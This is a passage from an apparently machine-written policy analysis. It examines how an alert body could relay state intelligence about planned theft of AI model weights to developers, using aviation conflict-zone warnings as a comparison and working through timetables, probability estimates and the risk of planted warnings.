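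The confidence statement has three grades: low for a chance below 10 per cent, moderate for 10 to 40 per cent and high for anything above that. Ranges this broad reveal little about the number of sources, but a firm can still apply the cost-loss rule to them. A moderate grade justifies the $2 million reset, because the whole range is well above the reset's 2 per cent threshold. It does not settle whether to pay for the $30 million shutdown, because the shutdown's 30 per cent threshold falls within the range.

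The timetable starts when the informant's report reaches A's duty officer at 08:00 on 1 March.

| Hour | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A | The duty officer fills in the form using standard wording, and the official who controls the report approves it |
| 3 | A | Sends the form to the alert body and the Secret version to B's service |
| 3–5 | Alert body | Calls A back, checks the steps and searches its own records |
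| 5–8 | B | Says whether the form is a fair summary; if it does not answer in time, the alert goes out without that sentence |
| 8 | Alert body | Sends the same text to all three developers |
| 8–10 | Alert body | Telephones each head of security |
| 20 | Developers | Finish limiting the accounts that can copy weights |
| 32 | Developers | Report what they found in their login records |
| 36 | Alert body | Sends all three an update, with a new grade if A has changed its estimate |

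This schedule is optimistic. The first three hours are the most likely to overrun, because the official who controls the report may want to consult the informant's handler. If the body gave C 72 hours to object, as ICAO did, that would use up three of the ten days.

The developers need a way to ask questions after the alert arrives. The body could run a desk that forwards each question to A without naming the developer, and A could promise to reply within six hours, even if only to say that it cannot answer. If the developer in C asks which staff are most at risk, A might suggest starting with contractors. The body would give the same answer to the other two developers. It would also notify all three when the alert expires.

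The search of login records matters more than it may seem, because it gives developers evidence of their own. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an attempted theft at 20 per cent. If the plot is real, there is a 50 per cent chance that the search turns up a suspicious login, since thieves often test stolen passwords. If it is not, there is a 10 per cent chance of finding one by coincidence. After a suspicious login, the chance that the plot is real becomes:

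(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. The developer should reset its logins in either case, but shut down only if the search finds something. A developer choosing between a shutdown and doing nothing would cut its expected loss from $20 million to $15.4 million by searching first. That saving of $4.6 million is more than the $3 million saved by learning the source in the earlier example. The figures are invented, but they show how a developer can partly replace secret evidence with its own.

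### A planted warning

Suppose A has no informant but fills in the form anyway to slow down its rivals. If the developers follow the alert, each spends $2 million on resets, including A's own developer, which receives the same text. A gains little and risks its credibility with the body. A false alert would be far more tempting if it could make rivals stop training for ten days. The body should therefore never recommend a shutdown on the word of one state. It should wait for a second state with its own source or for suspicious logins at a developer.

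B's confirmation offers less protection than it appears to, because B can confirm only that A has a report and that the form matches it, and A could have invented the report. B might also be a close ally of A and happy to see C's developer lose time. Confirmation from a state on poor terms with A would be more convincing, but A is unlikely to show such a state its intelligence.

The body could track how often each state's alerts proved correct, but the results would be hard to interpret. If developers reset their logins and no theft follows, the alert may have been false or it may have prevented a theft. Emergencies would also be rare, so it could take years to spot a state that lied occasionally.

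A state planning a theft could also plant a warning and watch which accounts its target locked first. Developers should therefore keep their replies brief, and the body should not pass details of their defences to the state that sent the warning.

A state may also withhold some true warnings. The body can partly make up for this by accepting reports from other states about the plots that state leaves out. For this reason, no state should be able to veto warnings that embarrass it.

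### A state that stays silent

If A decides to protect its informant by telling nobody, the body has no warning to send. Treaty duties may not change this, because intelligence services have many reasons to keep quiet. States at war similarly have many reasons to keep their airspace open. ICAO's rules were due to require states with a conflict zone to issue a notice about it from November 2020, but the Board had found in 2019 that Ukraine was the only state known to have restricted flights over a conflict on its own territory.

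Login records from developers would make the body less dependent on A, but only once the thieves had started. The body should also tell developers plainly that getting no alert does not mean they are safe, just as the Board warned airlines about the absence of notices.

### A developer that asks for proof

The developer in C may reply that it will not disrupt its work without seeing the evidence. The body cannot show it any, but it can prove that the alert is genuine, explain what the grade means and point out that the first steps take little effort. If the developer still doubts the alert, it can begin with the search, which could give it the proof it wants.

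The developers in A and B can also ask their own governments for a classified briefing, but C's government has no report to brief from. The developer in C therefore knows less than the others, despite receiving the same wording, and is the most likely to hesitate. Similarly, airlines with good links to an intelligence service learn the reasoning behind a bulletin, while the rest have to trust it.

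An alert body without access to secrets could therefore get developers to take easy precautions within a day, but it would struggle to get them to take burdensome ones unless they found evidence of the threat themselves.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

A public bulletin about a missile battery lets airlines avoid it and does little to help its operators. A public alert about theft from AI developers would tip off the thieves, so an alert body has to send its warnings privately. This makes equal access much harder, because the body must decide which developers are at risk, and a small developer it overlooks will not find the alert on a website.

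Satellites and radar can detect large weapons, so several states can often confirm the same danger to aircraft. European officials can therefore compare what their services know about Mali, but A's partners may have nothing to compare with the report from A's informant.

An airline can also fly around a war, though this usually takes extra fuel and time. An AI developer has to make its own systems harder to use, for a period nobody can specify exactly, because it cannot move its staff and model weights out of reach of a thief who has working logins.

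Governments also share fewer interests in AI than in aviation safety. Almost none wants an airliner shot down, but some would welcome a foreign developer losing control of its model weights, or would want a copy themselves. ICAO's members had that shared interest in protecting airliners, and ICAO had set common rules since the 1940s, but they still expected to need until at least 2020 to finish the changes they began after MH17.
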